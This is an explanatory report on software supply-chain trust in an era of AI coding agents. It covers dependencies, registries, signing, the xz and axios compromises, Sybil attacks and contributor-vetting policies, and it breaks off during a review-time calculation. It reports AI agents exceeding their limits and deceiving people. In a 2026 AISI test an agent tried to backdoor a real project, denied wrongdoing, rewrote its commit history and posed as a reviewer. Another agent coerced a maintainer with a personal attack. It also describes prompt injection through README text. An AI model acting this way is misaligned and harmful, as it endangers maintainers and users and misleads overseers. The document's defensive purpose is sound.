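# Trust in the software supply chain when AI agents write, choose and install code

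## How software reaches a computer and who is trusted on the way

Few programs are written entirely by the people whose names are on them. A company that builds a website writes some of the code and downloads the rest, mostly for free, from public collections on the internet, and the people who wrote those parts did the same. The software supply chain is the route by which code reaches a computer. It includes the people who write and review the code, the machines that turn it into files, the services that store and deliver the files, and the programs that install and update them. In *Open-Source Supply Chain Security* (2026), Russ Cox, who led the development of the Go programming language for more than a decade, defines an attack on this chain as "the nefarious alteration of trusted software before delivery".

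The word "nefarious" separates deliberate attacks from the honest mistakes that borrowed code also carries. In 2021 researchers discovered a mistake in Log4j, a logging library for Java, that made it fetch and run code from any internet address if a logged message had a certain form. In 2024 somebody deliberately planted a backdoor (a hidden way in) in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems include.

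### From a contributor's change to a running program

Suppose one developer is writing a small web application in JavaScript, a booking page for a village hall. The developer writes perhaps a thousand lines and gets the rest from packages. A package is reusable code that somebody has published under a name and a version number, and the packages a program needs are its dependencies. The booking page depends on Express, which handles web requests, and on a package invented for this example, which reads dates. Express has its own dependencies, which are transitive dependencies of the booking page. The developer has probably never heard of most of them.

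A stranger notices that the date package misreads 29 February. The package's source code, the text that programmers read and write, is in a repository on a hosting service such as GitHub. A repository is a shared folder that keeps every past version. The stranger copies it, corrects the mistake and opens a pull request, a proposal to change the project's code. A maintainer, someone with authority to accept changes or publish the package, then decides whether to accept the proposal. The maintainer may read every line or may just glance at the change and see that the automatic tests pass, and the package's users cannot easily tell which.

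The source code then goes through a build pipeline, a series of automated steps that turn it into the file users download. The pipeline also fetches tools of its own. With JavaScript, the file may still resemble the source, but a compiler for C or Rust produces machine code that hardly anyone can read. As Ken Thompson explained in 1984, a doctored compiler can add a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source. Even plain builds are large. Go's own command-line tool uses no outside code, but building it takes 714 commands and involves 297 packages, according to Cox in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*.

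The maintainer, or the pipeline acting for them, uploads the file to a registry, a public service from which anyone can download packages. JavaScript's main registry is npm and Python's is PyPI. The registry checks that the upload comes with a valid credential for an account with rights to that package name, but it cannot check who is using the credential. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) reported that npm did not require a link between a package and any public repository, so a release could contain code that the repository did not. Several registries now let maintainers tie releases to a named repository and pipeline, but doing so is optional.

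Developers install dependencies with the command `npm install`. It reads a file in which the developer has listed the direct dependencies, each with a range of acceptable versions. The range `^2.4.0` admits everything from 2.4.0 up to, but not including, 3.0.0. The command picks a version in the range, normally the newest, then does the same for that package's own dependencies, and so on. Two people who run it a week apart can therefore get different code. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version and hash of every dependency. But as the programmer Andrew Nesbitt (2026) points out in *npm's defaults are bad*, `npm install` rewrites the lockfile when it disagrees with the developer's list, whereas the less familiar `npm ci` stops. In March 2026, npm also still ran any installation script in any of these packages by default, with the full permissions of the user who ran the command.

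A hash is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and the procedure is designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. So anyone who already knows the right hash can fetch the file from an untrusted server and check it against the hash. To make a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to compute a value from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that value. A valid signature proves that somebody holding the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the file is safe or that the right person holds the key.

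Cox calls software authentication the nearest thing to a success story in this field, except that the person checking a signature still has to know who should have signed. Go avoids this problem with a public database that stores the hash of each version of each public Go package the first time anyone requests it. Later downloads must match that hash. The first copy might be malicious, but everyone gets the same copy, and nobody can replace it later without detection. Signatures are still useful when files leave the registry and pass through the mirrors, company caches and offline transfers that *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) describes.

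Some months later, version 2.4.1 of the date package appears with the leap-day fix, and the booking page picks it up with little effort from its developer. A malicious release travels the same way. At the end of March 2026, an attacker took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a package for making web requests with 83 million downloads a week, and published two bad versions. Both added a dependency that the attacker had already put on npm, whose installation script placed remote-control software on the machine. The bad versions were available for two to three hours. Checking the download against the hash in npm's own listing would not have helped, because the listing gave the hash of the file the attacker had uploaded. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reports that the bad version 0.30.4 came from the same account as the genuine 0.30.3, so checking the publisher's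 name would not have helped either.

### Seven assumptions

Whoever runs the booking page has taken all of the following on trust, usually without thinking about it:

1. Contributors are who they seem to be and mean well.
2. Someone competent read each change before the project accepted it.
3. The published file came from the source code that people reviewed.
4. Only people with the project's authority publish under its name.
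5. Whoever installs a package gets the package they meant to get.
6. If a release is bad, other people notice in time.
7. The tools along the way do only what their users intend.

Attackers have got past nearly all of these. *Supply chain attacks are exploiting our assumptions* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, collects many of the cases. Whoever planted the xz backdoor had first made useful contributions for about two years and become a co-maintainer, so it was reasonable, though wrong, to assume good faith. In 2020 intruders at SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, inserted code during the build, so reviewing the source would not have revealed it. The company then put its genuine signature on the result and sent it to thousands of organisations as an ordinary update.

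A typing error can be enough to install the wrong package. In 2022 somebody published `rustdecimal` on Rust's registry to catch people who forgot the underscore in `rust_decimal`. For five days that same year, people who installed nightly test versions of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, received a stranger's `torchtriton` from PyPI instead of PyTorch's own component of that name. Attackers can also turn trusted tools against their users. In August 2025, malicious releases of Nx, a build tool, contained scripts that used the AI assistants already on victims' machines to help look for cryptocurrency wallets and access keys.

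The assumptions also depend on each other. Careful review does little good if the published file wasn't built from the reviewed code, and a careful publisher can still pass on a careless one's work. In *Transitive trust* (2026), Nesbitt compares two maintainers whose packages look identical on the registry, one who checks everything and one who accepts a stranger's new build tool almost unread.

### Packagers and open registries

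The server that hosts the booking page probably runs Linux, which reached it by an older route. A Linux distribution, such as Debian or Ubuntu, is an operating system together with thousands of programs that the distribution's own maintainers have gathered. These maintainers, or packagers, take an author's release, build it, often adapt it, and keep it in test versions of the distribution before it enters the stable one. npm and PyPI have no packagers between author and user, so an author can publish within minutes of opening an account.

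Vu, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions*, interviewed seven maintainers from five distributions about how they keep malicious code out. Several said that being slow is a strength because staged releases leave time for scrutiny. Only Wolfi actively scanned updates for malware. Three of the researchers work for the company that maintains Wolfi. The other four distributions had focused on signatures and on builds that outsiders can repeat.

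The xz case is fair evidence that slowness helps, but it also involved a lot of luck. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the problem after wondering why remote logins were using so much processor time. By then the bad release had reached Debian's newest versions, though not the stable branches of the major distributions. The case also shows that a packager is both another reader of the code and another party to trust. OpenSSH, the remote-login program, does not itself need xz, but Debian had modified it to use a system library that loaded xz's code. Cox calls that change a key enabler of the attack.

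Registries also have some protection. GitHub, which runs npm, reports that more than 30,000 packages are published there each day, hundreds of them containing malicious code. It scans every version automatically, and a person confirms each detection before the company acts on it. That is too much code for people to read in full, as an ideal packager would. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that checking one new release of each of the 400 most popular packages would mean reading over 100,000 changed lines. Delaying new releases also holds back security fixes along with attacks.

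### How many strangers one installation involves

Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how many outside parties a person trusts by installing one npm package. They mapped the dependencies of all 676,539 packages on npm in April 2018, then counted the packages each one relied on, directly or indirectly, and the accounts with publishing rights over them. On average, installing a package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Influence was so concentrated that 20 well-chosen accounts could together reach more than half of npm.

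Newer counts mostly cover packages, not people. In *Pinning Is Futile* (2025), He, Vasilescu and Kästner resolved the dependencies of 10,000 active GitHub projects. In *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (2025), Arafat did the same for 50 popular packages in each of ten ecosystems. For *How many dependencies an npm package and project has* (2026), a small website-monitoring firm installed common starter kits and counted what was installed. One recent count of people, *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), covers the accounts behind the dependencies of 39 Python libraries.

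| What someone installs | Data from | Packages involved | Accounts that can publish them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average npm package | April 2018 | 79 others | 39 | Zimmermann and colleagues |
| Median GitHub project using npm, as it runs in production | September 2023 | 11 direct, 150 transitive | no count | He and colleagues |
| Median GitHub project using npm, with development tools | September 2023 | 23 direct, 848 transitive | no count | He and colleagues |
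| Popular npm package, mean of 50 | 2025 | 84 others | no count | Arafat |
| Express 5.2 | 2026 | 68, itself included | no count | *How many dependencies an npm package and project has* |
| Starter project for Next.js, a web framework | 2026 | 348 | no count | *How many dependencies an npm package and project has* |
| 39 Python libraries together | 2026 | 88 transitive | 128 | *Stdlib or Third-Party?* |

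These figures measure different things, and people often quote one as if it were another. A package is usually much smaller than a finished project. Averages also mislead, because a few packages with very many dependencies pull them up. Among the npm packages that He and colleagues sampled, the mean number of transitive production dependencies was 66 and the median was 11. Many packages have no dependencies. Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*, found that 61% of about 1.08 million npm packages had at least one, and in the monitoring firm's smaller samples the share was closer to half.

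Development tools make the largest difference, accounting for 87% of the Next.js starter's dependency tree. They never run on the finished site, but they do run on the developer's machine, which holds the passwords and publishing credentials. A few hundred packages is a fair guess for the booking page with its tools. The number of people behind them is harder to guess, since one account often controls many packages. Commit, a company that sells trust scores for packages, reports in *State of npm Supply Chain Trust* (2026) that seven of npm's ten most downloaded packages have a single maintainer. Having only one maintainer leaves fewer people to trust, but no other maintainer to notice if the account is misused.

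A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, and some laws require suppliers to provide one. A scanner compares the list with a database of known flaws. When the Log4j flaw became public, most companies needed weeks or months to find out which of their programs were affected and update them. With current SBOMs, they can find the affected programs by searching. An SBOM helps much less against a new attack that is not yet in the database. The malicious axios release, for example, would have appeared in the SBOM under its correct name and version number.

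### Why small risks add up, and why they arrive together

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a program relies on 300 publishers, that each has a 0.1% chance in a year of being compromised, and that these events are independent. One publisher gets through the year safely with probability 0.999, and all 300 do with probability 0.999^300, about 0.74. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

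1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 0.26,

or about 26%. With 39 publishers it would be just under 4%. Nobody has measured the 0.1%, and halving it brings the 26% down to 14%. A compromise somewhere among the 300 also does harm only to those who install the bad release before someone withdraws it.

The least realistic assumption here is that publishers fail independently. Shared tools add few bad years but make the worst one much worse. Suppose all 300 publishers use one tool, with a 1% yearly chance of a compromise that takes them all down. The chance of at least one failure in a year rises only from 26% to 27%, but the chance that all 300 fail in the same year rises from 1 in 10^900, which is effectively zero, to 1 in 100.

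In 2025, an attacker altered `reviewdog/actions-setup`, a small component that projects use in their build pipelines on GitHub. A second component relied on it, and `tj-actions/changed-files`, which thousands of projects used, relied on the second. The altered code was meant to expose those projects' secrets. In September 2025, a self-spreading program searched infected machines for npm credentials and used them to publish further infected packages, more than 40 in all. GitHub says the past year's attacks followed this pattern of stealing secrets from one project and using them to enter others.

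Attackers also reuse methods that work. In *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*, Filippo Valsorda, a professional maintainer of Go packages, sorted 18 compromises by how the attacker first got in. Five began with a deceptive email or similar trick to obtain a maintainer's login. Another five began with the same kind of mistake, running GitHub's automation with high privileges on material that a stranger had submitted. Publishers with the same habits on the same platform share weaknesses, so 300 of them present considerably fewer than 300 independent chances of compromise.

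### What coding agents change

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and changes code over many steps with little supervision. An ordinary program called a harness passes the model tasks, carries out its commands and sets its permissions. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six levels of autonomy and singles out two thresholds. An agent crosses one when it begins to run commands instead of only proposing text, so a mistake can reach the developer's machine. It crosses the other when people stop approving each step and see only the finished result. The same product can work on either side of both thresholds, depending on how it is set up. An agent could write, review and publish the leap-day fix, and could also choose the date package for the booking page and install it there.

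*Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), a guide from two foundations that support open-source projects, argues that AI changes velocity but not the fundamentals of security. Velocity alone can raise the risk of installing a bad package. The bad axios versions, for example, were available for about three hours. A developer who installs packages at a random time once a week has about a 2% chance of doing so during a period that long, while an agent that starts a fresh installation every hour is certain to. Nesbitt notes that agents also often use `npx`, a command that fetches the latest version of a package and runs it immediately, with no lockfile.

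The number of reports can strain maintainers. Aniszczyk and colleagues describe a dozen people with the same tools finding the same flaw at about the same time and all reporting it, leaving a maintainer to sort through the reports. Credible identities also take less effort to build. The xz attacker put about two years of credible work into one account before misusing it, and an agent could plausibly maintain many such accounts at once. According to the guide, nobody can be sure of recognising an AI-written contribution. A long record of useful patches, once decent evidence of a committed person, is now weaker evidence.

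If the same model writes and reviews a change, the review is less independent and may well miss the flaws that the model missed while writing. Thousands of projects may share this weakness because they rely on the same model. Jha and colleagues point out that deliberate tampering with a widely used model reaches every project that depends on it, however careful each project is.

The claim that the fundamentals are unchanged looks weakest on obedience, because an agent reads the comments in a file, which a conventional compiler ignores. The developer's request, the project's files, web pages and the output of commands all enter the model as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from information. The agent can therefore treat a sentence in a package's documentation as a command, which is called prompt injection. A human developer would be suspicious of a line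 in a README asking for the project's passwords, but an agent with access to those passwords may send them.

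## Deciding whether to accept work from an unknown contributor

The maintainer of the date package receives the leap-day fix as a pull request from an account they have never seen. It is a few lines long and the tests pass. The maintainer has to decide whether to accept it. If more good patches follow, the maintainer may also have to decide whether to let the stranger approve other people's changes and publish releases. The second decision is more dangerous, because as a maintainer the stranger may be able to merge bad patches without anyone else's approval.

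### What maintainers have gone by

Few projects check contributors' identity documents. Maintainers have mostly relied on a person's record of good work, reputation and patience. Someone who answers review comments for months and takes on dull jobs probably has no malicious intent.

A record of useful patches and endorsements doesn't prove that a contributor is honest, but faking one used to take so much time that most criminals had easier options. An impostor who wanted a year of useful patches on record had to write them. To fake an endorsement, the impostor had to win over a real person or invent one with a believable past.

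How strongly a good record suggests honesty depends on how much more common it is among honest people than among impostors. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 would-be maintainers is an impostor, and that half of the honest ones but only 1% of the impostors have a year of good patches. About one in 50,000 people with that record is then an impostor. If automation lets half of the impostors produce the same record, the figure rises to one in 1,000, the same as among all would-be maintainers. The record still shows that the contributor can write working code, but it no longer helps distinguish honest contributors from impostors.

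### The Sybil problem

Endorsements are weaker still, because one person can write all of them. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) analyses this problem in computer networks that have no central authority and protect themselves by relying on several members at once. That protection fails if one attacker can pose as many members.

Douceur considered networks that make each newcomer prove itself by doing some work, such as solving a puzzle. The work has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an attacker with ρ times that member's resources can pass as ρ members (rounded down), even if the network tests everyone at the same time. If it tests them at different times, the attacker can do the work for one identity after another and gain an unlimited number of identities. Requiring *q* existing members to vouch for each newcomer does not help much either, because an attacker who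 controls *q* identities can use them to vouch for any number of others.

Open-source projects can't ask more of newcomers than a volunteer with a few free evenings can give, and they never test everyone at once, so one operator can maintain several accounts. If keeping one account credible-looking takes three hours a week, a person working 30 hours a week can run ten accounts, while an agent running day and night can run 56. Adding a second copy of the agent requires only more computing power.

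Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, it is always possible in practice for one person to pose as many. Five approving comments from five unknown accounts may all be the work of one person. A maintainer can partly avoid this problem by counting only endorsements from people they already know independently, an option a computer network lacks.

### How an impostor became a maintainer of xz

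The XZ Utils backdoor shows the work an attacker had to do by hand to gain a maintainer's trust. Lasse Collin had maintained the project for years, largely alone and unpaid. In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch to the project's mailing list, then followed it with useful ones.

The pressure on Collin began in April 2022, when an account named Jigar Kumar complained that Jia Tan's patches were waiting too long. Another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised, mentioned long-term mental health problems and pointed out that xz was an unpaid hobby. Kumar also wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer, and Ens suggested that Collin hand the project over. By the end of June, Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer already.

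Neither complainer seems to have been active anywhere else online, and both went quiet once Jia Tan had a role. Nobody has proved that one person or group ran all three accounts, but it is the obvious explanation. If so, the invented complainers both endorsed Jia Tan and made a tired maintainer feel that many users were waiting for him to step aside.

In March 2023, Jia Tan published a first release and became the contact for bugs found by Google's free automatic testing service. In July, Jia Tan got a feature of the service switched off that might have exposed the later backdoor. The backdoored version came out in February 2024, 28 months after Jia Tan's first patch. Part of the attack was in release files that did not match the public source. New accounts then pressed Linux distributions to adopt the version quickly.

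Andres Freund discovered the xz backdoor through its technical symptoms, not through Jia Tan's reputation. He was puzzled by remote logins that took only about half a second longer than they should have, and he remembered some odd memory errors from earlier tests. He traced both to xz and published a warning on 29 March 2024.

### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests what new AI models can do. In July 2026 it was running a hacking exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated company network. Nobody told the agents to attack anyone outside that network. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine and discovered that an agent had sent malicious code to a real project on GitHub.

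AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took these actions in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five.

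That fraction is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. Most of the 17 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

The worst case began when the agent, searching the internet for anything connected with its exercise, found a repository whose name happened to match a word from the exercise's theme. That led it to a second developer, whose email domain happened to match another clue. Neither the repository nor the developer had anything to do with the test. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent planned to put a backdoor in the second developer's software and wait for an automatic update to carry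 it onto a machine in the simulated network.

A rogue Mythos 5 agent kept up a supply chain attack for 34 hours. It studied a project's maintainers, then opened a pull request that combined malicious code with a working bug fix. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned a maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent denied this and rewrote the history of its changes to remove the evidence. It also used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The maintainer still refused the change.

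AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and the conditions were unusual. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the task had no permitted solution, though agents broke the limits in other runs with correct instructions too. Ordinary users cannot buy either model in this configuration.

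For a maintainer the case is still alarming. Nobody chose the project for its importance, so being small and obscure did not protect it. The deception was also not very good, since the agent acted in a hurry from accounts with no history, and one careful reader was enough to expose it. UK AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An agent that first spent a few months sending honest patches would have looked much more like Jia Tan.

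### Whether it matters that the target is real

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the incident in October with a simulator in place of the internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

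A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task it regularly replaces its working history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then let the model continue. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

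After about four factual additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it still attacked in every sample even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition worked far better than the facts, but an agent that still attacks about one time in eight is hardly safe. A maintainer who tells an agent "I'm a real person" is giving it the kind of information that prevented no attacks here.

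Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, the repository contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often concluded from this that the maintainer must be an AI, though plenty of human developers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found, from every model they questioned, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was fake, which allowed the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, but they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model and treat their explanation of the cause as tentative.

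The team then ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four models in 1% or fewer.

The low figures are less reassuring than they look. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but when it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 behaved much better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would remain in a setting that didn't look like a test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs the model stated that the results of its commands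 were fabricated. All these results come from hacking exercises with safeguards off, so they are little help in estimating how often an agent would attack a project while doing ordinary programming.

### A reputation built in days

Agents can also build a record without doing anything malicious. In February 2026 the news site CSO Online described a GitHub account named Kai Gritun, which had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within days of being created. Maintainers accepted some of them, including at Nx, the build tool that attackers had compromised the previous August. In an email offering to help with another project, Kai Gritun introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent and cited its accepted changes as a reference.

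Nobody reported a backdoor in this work, and the projects presumably got some useful fixes. The case matters because of how quickly Kai Gritun built a reputation. It collected references from several large projects in about the time a volunteer might spend on a single patch, while Jia Tan needed months to become a familiar name at one. Kai Gritun deserves credit for disclosing that it was an AI, but a disclosure by email reaches only the recipients. Knowing that a contributor is an AI also doesn't help much without knowing who runs it and what they want.

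Refusing an agent's contribution can also harm the maintainer. In the same month, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a pull request from an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun. The agent researched him and published a personal attack accusing him of bias and gatekeeping, according to the AI Incident Database's *Open-source maintainers* page. Anthropic (2026) describes the post as an attempt to coerce him into changing his mind. Kumar and Ens had put similar pressure on Collin, but this time a person only had to set up the agent.

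### Five policies compared

Some projects don't take code from outsiders. SQLite, a database that runs on practically every phone, has worked this way for years, and tldraw, a drawing tool, began closing outsiders' pull requests automatically in January 2026. This policy ends the problem of patches from strangers, but it also ends the usual way of finding new maintainers. Without them, a project can end up like xz, which was such an easy target because it had one exhausted maintainer and no successors.

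A milder rule requires contributors to say whether they used AI. Mitchell Hashimoto, who co-founded the software company HashiCorp, introduced one in August 2025 for Ghostty, a terminal program. Disclosure helps reviewers know what sort of mistakes to look for, and it gives the project a clear reason to remove someone who lied. It will not stop an impostor, such as an agent that invents a second person to praise its code.

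In February 2026 Hashimoto released Vouch, which keeps a plain text list of the people a project trusts to take part. An automatic check can close pull requests from anyone not on the list. At Ghostty, a newcomer explains in their own words what they want to change, and a maintainer can then vouch for them. Maintainers can also denounce people, and projects can import each other's lists.

Hashimoto mainly wants to stop the many plausible but worthless patches written by AI, and Vouch is well suited to that. It is weaker against a deliberate attacker, since a language model can easily write a short, sensible introduction, and Jia Tan would surely have got on the list. Shared lists also bring back Douceur's third problem, because a project that admits anyone vouched for by any of 20 other projects is only as careful as the least careful of them. Importing denunciations does less damage to security,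 though a malicious or mistaken one could shut an innocent person out of many projects at once.

Verified identity comes closest to the central authority that Douceur thought necessary. Debian has long asked prospective full members to get existing members to sign their cryptographic keys, usually after meeting in person and looking at identity documents. This makes it hard for one person to pose as ten, but it doesn't show that the person means well. Governments can issue false papers, and North Korean workers have used stolen identities to get remote programming jobs at American companies. A verified person can also let an AI agent use their account.

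*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a newer approach that would reveal less. Each credential would prove that its holder is a real person without disclosing who they are, and each issuer would give only one to each person. This would limit the number of fake endorsers while letting people keep using pseudonyms. Projects can't rely on it yet, because no such credential is in wide use among programmers.

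The last policy is to ignore the contributor and judge only the code. It is the fairest policy, and reading the code is what worked in the AISI case. But it depends entirely on reviewers having enough time and skill, and it can't be used to decide who should become a maintainer, because that decision is about code that hasn't been written yet.

| Policy | Who still gets through | Cost to newcomers | Cost to pseudonymous contributors |
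|---|---|---|---|
| No outside code | Anyone the project later invites in | They can report bugs but can't build a record | Same as for other outsiders |
| Disclosure of AI use | Anyone willing to lie | Small, though honest AI users may get a colder reception | None |
| Vouching | Patient impostors, and people vouched for by a careless project | A delay, and more difficulty for people who know nobody | Low if they keep one name, but a new name means starting again |
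| Verified identity | People with false papers, and real people with bad intentions | Travel or paperwork, and exclusion for those without accepted documents | High, since somebody learns their legal name, which can be dangerous under a hostile government |
| Judging only the code | Anyone whose malicious code the reviewers miss | None at the start, but long waits if the queue grows | None |

For a single patch, judging the code is usually the best of these, with vouching to keep the queue manageable. Verified identity is too much to demand for a leap-day fix. A project can reasonably ask for much more before giving someone the right to publish releases to millions of machines. A project that wants to keep pseudonymous maintainers can let them approve changes but require a second person for every release.

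### Handling a first contribution

A maintainer can deal with a stranger's pull request roughly as follows.

1. Look before running anything. GitHub can hold back automatic tests for first-time contributors until a maintainer approves them. Those tests should have no access to passwords or publishing credentials.
2. Confirm the problem independently. If 29 February really does come out wrong, the bug is real whoever reported it.
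3. Cut the change down to what the problem needs. Ask the contributor to remove anything unrelated, even if it looks like an improvement.
4. Read every remaining line, including tests, build scripts and new dependencies. Refuse files that a person can't read, or generate them again from a source you trust.
5. If the fix is small, consider writing it yourself and thanking the contributor for the report. This takes a few minutes and means that no stranger's code enters the project.
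6. Ignore approval from accounts you don't know. If you want a second opinion, choose the person yourself and ask them somewhere other than the pull request.
7. If anyone says the code is malicious, save a copy straight away, because the contributor may be able to rewrite the history. Only run the code on an isolated machine, and report the account to the hosting service.
8. Treat the next contribution in the same way. Decide in advance what someone must do to gain more authority, and never decide it while people are complaining about delays.

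Pressure is the warning sign that the xz and AISI cases most clearly share. In April 2024, two weeks after Freund's discovery, the Open Source Security Foundation and the OpenJS Foundation warned of similar attempts on JavaScript projects. The suspicious behaviour they listed included friendly but persistent requests for maintainer status from people the project hardly knew, support from other unknown accounts, and false urgency. It is also a bad sign when a contributor attacks a critic instead of answering the criticism, rewrites the history after being challenged, or wants to weaken a test or take over the address that receives security reports.

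A new account, a pseudonym, clumsy English or an AI-written patch is only a weak warning sign by itself, because it is also common among honest contributors. Jia Tan had an established account, a long record and the maintainer's gratitude by the time the backdoor went into XZ Utils.

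## Reviewing code that arrives faster than people can read it

The leap-day fix is a few lines long, so the maintainer of the date package can read all of it. In the AISI incident, one careful reader was enough to expose the malicious change. But both reviews depend on somebody having time to read the code, and coding agents now write code much faster than people can read it.

### Does anyone read open code?

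Supporters of open source have long argued that public code is safer because anyone can inspect it. In the 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond turned the idea into a slogan: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

The best-known counterexample is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. One of its features let a computer send another a short message and ask for it back. The sender stated the message's length, and OpenSSL didn't check it. Anyone who sent one byte and claimed to have sent 64,000 got back whatever lay next to that byte in memory, which could include passwords and private keys. A second developer had reviewed the change before the project accepted it at the end of 2011. The flaw stayed in the public code for more than two years, until researchers at Google and the security firm Codenomicon independently found it in 2014.

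Flaws can go unnoticed even in code that many people read. Few projects have had as much scrutiny as curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Yet *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that engineers at the security firm Aisle, using AI tools, found 35 vulnerabilities in curl in about a year.

Most projects get far less attention than curl. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that publish open-source AI software. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the merged changes (those accepted into a project's code) in which they saw no sign of AI use. For accounts that used automation to merge hundreds of changes a quarter, the share reviewed this way was below 30%, down from about 50% in early 2024.

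A formal review can be a single click. Excluding the high-volume accounts, only 20–26% of pull requests had a human comment on a specific line. Comments per thousand lines had roughly halved since early 2024, which suggests reviewers were paying less attention, although cleaner or wordier code could have the same effect. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with an AI closed without explicit review. Among these, changes from people with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members.

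Updates to dependencies often contain unreviewed code. In 2022 Nasif Imtiaz and Laurie Williams checked the ten latest updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on each of four registries, including npm and PyPI. Every change in those updates had been reviewed in only 9% of the packages. Many packages have only one maintainer, so there is no second maintainer to review the changes.

### When pull requests double

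In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44. The company's total volume of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

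The company coped mainly by shifting code review to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests.

None of this raised the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one (reverts). That is decent evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but weaker evidence that it held steady, because He and colleagues also found that bug fixes grew faster than other work and couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or new.

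A steady revert rate is almost no evidence that reviewers would catch a deliberate flaw. Developers revert a change only after they notice something wrong with it. Accidental bugs often cause crashes and complaints, though even Heartbleed, which was an accident, went undetected for two years. Someone planting a backdoor tests it to make sure it causes no such symptoms.

The revert rate is also too coarse to reveal a few backdoors. Suppose a company merges 10,000 pull requests and later reverts 200 of them, or 2%. If five of the others contain backdoors that nobody discovers, the rate stays at 2%. Even if the company discovers and reverts all five, the rate rises only to 2.05%, a change too small to notice on a chart.

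### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The work took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once and one engineer supervising. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), is not independent, though it is candid about what went wrong.

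The original program had 535,496 lines. If a careful reader manages 400 lines an hour, reading that much code takes

535,496 ÷ 400 ≈ 1,340 hours,

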